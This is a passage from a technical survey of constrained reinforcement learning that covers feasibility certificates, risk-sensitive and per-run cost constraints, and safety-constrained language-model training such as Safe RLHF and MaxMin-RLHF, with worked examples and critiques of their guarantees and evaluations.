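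Li and colleagues use their search only to find a safe policy, but it can be extended into a similar two-sided test for full decision processes. Their rule for picking policies has low regret, so after $t$ episodes its total combined return is at most $R_t$ below that of any fixed policy, where $R_t$ grows roughly as $\sqrt t$. A feasible policy has a non-negative combined return under any weights, so if the observed total falls below $-R_t$ by more than the sampling error, then with high probability no feasible policy exists.

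When $v<0$, the total combined return must eventually drop below $-R_t$. The rule for setting weights also has low regret, which keeps the total at or below $vt$ plus a term of order $\sqrt t$, so the drop occurs after a number of episodes proportional to $1/v^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The agent can run both tests at once without knowing $v$ or its sign, but it may have to wait longer the closer $v$ is to zero. At $v=0$ the problem may be feasible, but with high probability neither test ever stops.

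## What a guarantee on expected returns means for safety

Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and no cost in the others. Its expected cost is 1, so it satisfies the constraint "expected cost at most 1". A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 1 in every run satisfies it too. The max-min game doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares only expected returns. If a cost of 100 represents a crash, the difference matters for safety, because only the first policy ever crashes.

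Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that an expected cost is only one statistic of the cost distribution and can miss rare catastrophes. They write about language models, but the objection applies to every method covered so far. A designer who shares it can limit something other than the expected cost:

| What the constraint limits | Does the max-min test still work? |
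|---|---|
| Expected total cost | Yes |
| Probability that a run's total cost exceeds a limit | Yes, if the state includes the total so far |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | Yes, with a separate game for each possible cut-off |
| Total cost of almost every run | Yes, if the state includes the remaining budget, but there is never any slack |
| Running total at every moment | As for the previous row |
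| Cost at every step | Yes, but it is simpler to rule out actions |
| Safety of every visited state | Yes, but it is simpler to find the states from which safety is possible |

The proof of the equivalence needs only a score for each policy on each constraint, and a policy that attains the maximum. The score could be a probability or a worst case. But such scores are usually not linear in the original occupancy measure, so the linear program and the infeasibility certificates work only after the designer changes the state or the rewards.

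In the second row, the agent gets a reward of $-1$ when its running total first exceeds the limit, so the expected return is the negative of the probability of exceeding it. With a limit of 10 per run and a permitted probability of 0.5%, the first policy above violates the constraint and the second satisfies it.

The third row uses the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and uses a formula by Rockafellar that, for a cost $C$, reads

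$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbf{E}\bigl[\max(C-z,\,0)\bigr]\right\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$, it equals 20 for the first policy and 1 for the second. For a fixed cut-off $z$, the expression in braces is an expected value, so the designer can solve one game per cut-off. The constraint is feasible if any of these games has a non-negative value. To prove infeasibility, the designer needs a separate certificate for every cut-off.

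### Limits that hold in every run

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows at most $\Delta$ units of damage per run, with probability 1. In its example, going left brings a reward and one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it is, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A stationary policy's choices can't depend on past damage, so the only feasible stationary policy always goes right.

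With $\Delta=3$, a stationary policy that goes left with probability $3/4$ also causes three units of damage on average. But it goes left at least four times with probability $(3/4)^4\approx0.32$, so it exceeds the budget in almost a third of runs. Stationary policies, which were enough for expected totals, are not enough for limits on each run.

Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and count damage only when the budget has run out. The constraint then requires the expected number of overruns to be zero, which is an ordinary constraint on an expected return. Since the number of overruns is never negative, the game value is zero if the problem is feasible and negative otherwise. Results that depend on slack (a positive game value) therefore no longer apply, and a policy with an error of $\varepsilon$ may exceed the budget with probability up to $\varepsilon$.

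A direct calculation avoids the game. Let $k(s,a)$ be the smallest budget with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Bigl[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Bigr],$$

where the maximum covers all possible next states and $d$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the right answer. In the example, going right needs a budget of 0 and going left needs 1. This recursion takes the worst case separately in each state, which was the mistake in the Q-learning rule of Gattami and colleagues. It is correct for this constraint because every possible run has to meet the limit.

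*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) studies the requirement that the running total of costs never exceeds the budget. This is stricter than limiting the final total only if costs can be negative. For example, costs of 2 and then $-2$ add up to zero but exceed a budget of 1 after the first step.

McMahan tests feasibility with a tree of possible situations, each consisting of a time, a state and a running total of costs. A situation is safe if at least one action leads only to safe situations. The test's running time grows with the square of the number of possible totals. With whole-number costs from 0 to 10 and 100 steps, there are at most 1,001 totals, but costs with many digits can produce exponentially many.

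Deciding whether a policy can satisfy the limits in every possible outcome is NP-hard, even for a game with two players, one state and two actions. This follows from the partition problem in the section on randomised policies, if each group's running total may not exceed half of the overall sum. Flipping a fair coin at every step meets both limits in expectation, but randomising doesn't help here because every outcome it can produce has to meet them too.

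### Limits at every step and in every state

If the limit applies to each step, an agent that knows the constraints can delete the forbidden actions. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) covers the case where the agent has to discover the constraints. Gattami assumes the primary reward is positive and at most $c$. If an action breaks a constraint, the agent gets $-c\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the reward. This cancels the most reward it could get afterwards, so a forbidden action never has a positive value, and ordinary Q-learning can solve the resulting problem.

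According to the published theorem, the problem is infeasible if any state-action pair has a value of zero or less. A single forbidden action meets this condition, even if the agent can always choose a permitted one. Gattami assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other under every policy. Under this assumption, the problem is feasible exactly when every state has at least one action with a positive value.

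A system may satisfy a limit now even though a later violation is inevitable. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent the crash. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) calls a state feasible if some policy can stay safe forever from there. The set of all such states is the maximum feasible region.

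One algorithm tests a policy by its discounted number of future violations, which is zero exactly when the policy is safe from that state. The threshold has to be exactly zero because, at $\gamma=0.99$, a crash after 1,000 steps adds only about 0.00004, so even a small tolerance can allow it. The algorithm improves safety outside the current feasible region and reward inside it. It had no violations on tasks with few dimensions, and fewer than existing methods on larger ones.

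Yang and colleagues assume deterministic transitions. One policy can then be safe from every feasible state, because it only has to choose an action that leads to another feasible state. Constraints on expected returns lack this property. In the example with states A and B, each starting state had a feasible stationary policy, but no stationary policy was feasible from both.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the constraint that the world imposes from the one that the designer uses for planning or training. In its braking example, a controller that planned only five steps ahead kept driving until it could no longer avoid a violation. A learned policy had a similar problem after 50 training steps but largely overcame it after 10,000. An infeasible result can therefore come from a poor policy or a badly chosen constraint,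 even when the car could have stopped in time.

### The case for expected costs

A limit on expected cost also limits the probability of disasters if costs can't be negative. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of at most 1 means that at most 1% of runs can cost 100 or more. The policy at the start of this section is the worst case that this bound allows. If a crash has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of zero, the expected cost is the probability of a crash, so a designer who tolerates only one crash in 10,000 runs can set the limit to 0.0001.

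Limits on expected cost are also easier to check. Sampling can show that an expected cost is below its limit, up to a known error, but it can't show that a failure has probability zero. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.3%. If the brakes fail once in a billion runs whatever the agent does, no policy satisfies an absolute ban on failure, so the ban can't be used to compare policies. The designer can still compare them by expected cost, and the Lagrange multiplier on the cost limit shows how much primary return would be lost if the limit were slightly stricter.

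For repeated costs such as energy or money, the average may be all that matters. Over a million independent runs, the first policy costs about a million in total, with a standard deviation of about 10,000. This argument doesn't apply to someone who takes part in only one run, or to an operator who can't recover from a single disaster.

### What a certificate depends on

A certificate of either kind is valid only for the rewards, policy class, dynamics and starting distribution used to calculate it. If the cost function leaves out a type of harm, a "feasible" policy may cause any amount of it. If the simulator is wrong, both a feasible policy and an infeasibility certificate may fail in the real world.

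The starting distribution matters most when different groups of people use the system. Suppose each run consists of one decision for one user, and the agent chooses between two styles of response with these expected costs:

| | Group A (90% of users) | Group B (10%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style $x$ | 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Style $y$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1.85 |

If the limit on the overall expected cost is 1, always choosing $x$ meets it with 0.05 to spare, even though group B's expected cost is five times the limit. In general, if costs are non-negative, a group with a share $q$ of the users can have an expected cost of up to $1/q$ without breaking this limit.

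Suppose instead that each group has its own objective, with the same limit, and the agent can't see which group a user belongs to. If it chooses $x$ with probability $p$, the margins are $1.5p-1$ for group A and $0.5-4.5p$ for group B. Both equal $-0.625$ at $p=1/4$. With weights of $3/4$ on A and $1/4$ on B, the weighted average of the margins is $-0.625$ for every $p$. At least one group therefore always misses its limit, so the problem is infeasible.

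If the agent can observe the group, it can choose $x$ for group A and $y$ for group B. Both groups then have an expected cost of 0.5, and the game value rises to $0.5$. The infeasibility certificate was valid only for policies that can't observe the group.

### Safe RLHF

Language-model training is now a major application of these ideas. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to produce responses with high predicted rewards. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to a reference model. In the single-turn version, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the run ends after one step. The distribution of prompts is the starting distribution.

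In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were early to treat this as a constrained problem. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. One network learned a reward for helpfulness and another learned a cost for harm. The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, with unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below.

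The original goal was to maximise expected reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. This is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues replaced the limit on every response with a limit on the expected cost, $\mathbf{E}[C]+d\le0$, where the designer chooses $d$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same replacement for a similar reason.

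The replacement weakens the constraint considerably. Since safe responses have negative costs, Markov's inequality doesn't apply, and very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If five responses out of six have a cost of 1 and the sixth has a cost of $-5$, the average is zero, so the model satisfies the constraint at $d=0$ even though most of its responses are harmful. Assigning a cost of 1 to unsafe responses and 0 to safe ones would prevent this, but it would treat all harms as equally serious.

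Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of data collection and Lagrangian training. According to human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's Elo score, a rating based here on human judges' pairwise comparisons, rose by about 364 for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

The main baseline combined reward and cost with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 rated all the resulting models below the one trained with Safe RLHF. This shows that searching for the weight automatically is useful, but not that fixed weights can't work. With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, each weight has a unique best response distribution, and using the optimal multiplier as the fixed weight would give the constrained optimum. The experiment tried no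 weight between 2 and 5.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) solves a max-min problem because a single reward model averages the preferences of groups that want different responses. When one group supplied ten times as many users as the other, such a model predicted the majority's choices with 71.6% accuracy and the minority's with only 42%.

MaxMin-RLHF sorts users into groups, learns one reward model per group and repeatedly trains the language model on the reward of whichever group is worst off. It has no thresholds and no separate primary reward, so a solution raises the lowest score as far as possible without establishing whether that score is acceptable. Safe RLHF instead maximises one reward subject to one limit.

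In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model led to positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the results. The table gives each trained model's percentage win rate against the original for each of the two groups. In the last row, the second group is the minority.

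| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5; 60.0 | 54.5; 56.0 | 57.8; 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0; 52.0 | 53.7; 54.0 | 55.9; 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1; 45.1 | 54.0; 46.0 | 56.0; 45.0 |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe evenly split groups for the max-min models, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The advantage in that row is about 1 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these differences could be noise.

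The game also compares rewards whose zero points are arbitrary. The reward models assume that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would therefore fit the data equally well, but it could stop the opponent from ever picking that group. Subtracting each group's expected reward under the reference model removes this arbitrary offset. The objective "return at least zero" then means that the group is no worse off than before training. The game value can't be negative, because the policy could always match the reference model, just as the agent in apprenticeship learning could always copy the expert.

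### Later methods

Chittepu and colleagues replace the expected-cost limit of Safe RLHF with first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the trained model exceed each cost level no more often than a reference model does. Each level adds a constraint on a probability, so the game has infinitely many objectives. The reference model always satisfies these constraints, but no policy can satisfy all of them with slack, because at very high cost levels both probabilities are zero. Neither of the two policies at the start of this section dominates the other, since one exceeds a cost of 50 more often and the other exceeds a cost of 0.5 more often. If the reference model often causes disasters, the constraints allow the trained model to cause them equally often.

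Other methods change how training works. SafeDPO uses supervised learning directly on labelled responses, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the balance of reward and cost while the model writes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles several limits at once, such as those on toxicity, deception and privacy violations, without learning a reward model. Its method asks people whether a response is safe, not only which of two is safer, because the safer one may still be unsafe.

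*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) observes that groups with different preferences often have values in common, and learns features that the groups share. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging preferences disadvantages minority groups, but its evidence comes from controlled preference data rather than a deployed system.

How a study measures harm matters as much as how it limits harm. Dai and colleagues measured harm with human labels as well as learned models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the public cost model from Safe RLHF for both training and evaluation. Training therefore favours responses with low predicted costs, including harmful ones that the cost model scores wrongly, and the evaluation repeats those errors. The combined cost model of Dai and colleagues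 classified 85.83% of test responses correctly. At that accuracy, it would misclassify about 142 of every 1,000 responses, far more than the 25 or so per 1,000 that people labelled as harmful in the final model's output.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. Its own method, HC-RLHF, builds on the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a model only if the model passes a statistical test on fresh data. A pass certifies that the tested model meets the constraint, but a failure is inconclusive. If a learned cost model scores the responses in this test, the certificate covers only predicted harm.

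Neither Safe RLHF nor MaxMin-RLHF reports an infeasibility certificate. A single limit on harm hardly needs one, because a model that refuses every request usually meets the limit. A certificate becomes relevant when a designer also limits unnecessary refusals. Suppose that 10% of prompts are ambiguous, half of these are harmful requests, and the model can't tell which. If it answers a share $p$ of the ambiguous prompts, it gives harmful answers to $5p$ percent of all prompts and needlessly refuses $5(1-p)$ percent. With a limit of 2% on each, the margins are $2-5p$ and $5p-3$. Weighting them equally gives a combined return of $-0.5$ for every $p$, so no policy of this model can meet both limits. A model that could tell harmful requests from harmless ones might still meet them.
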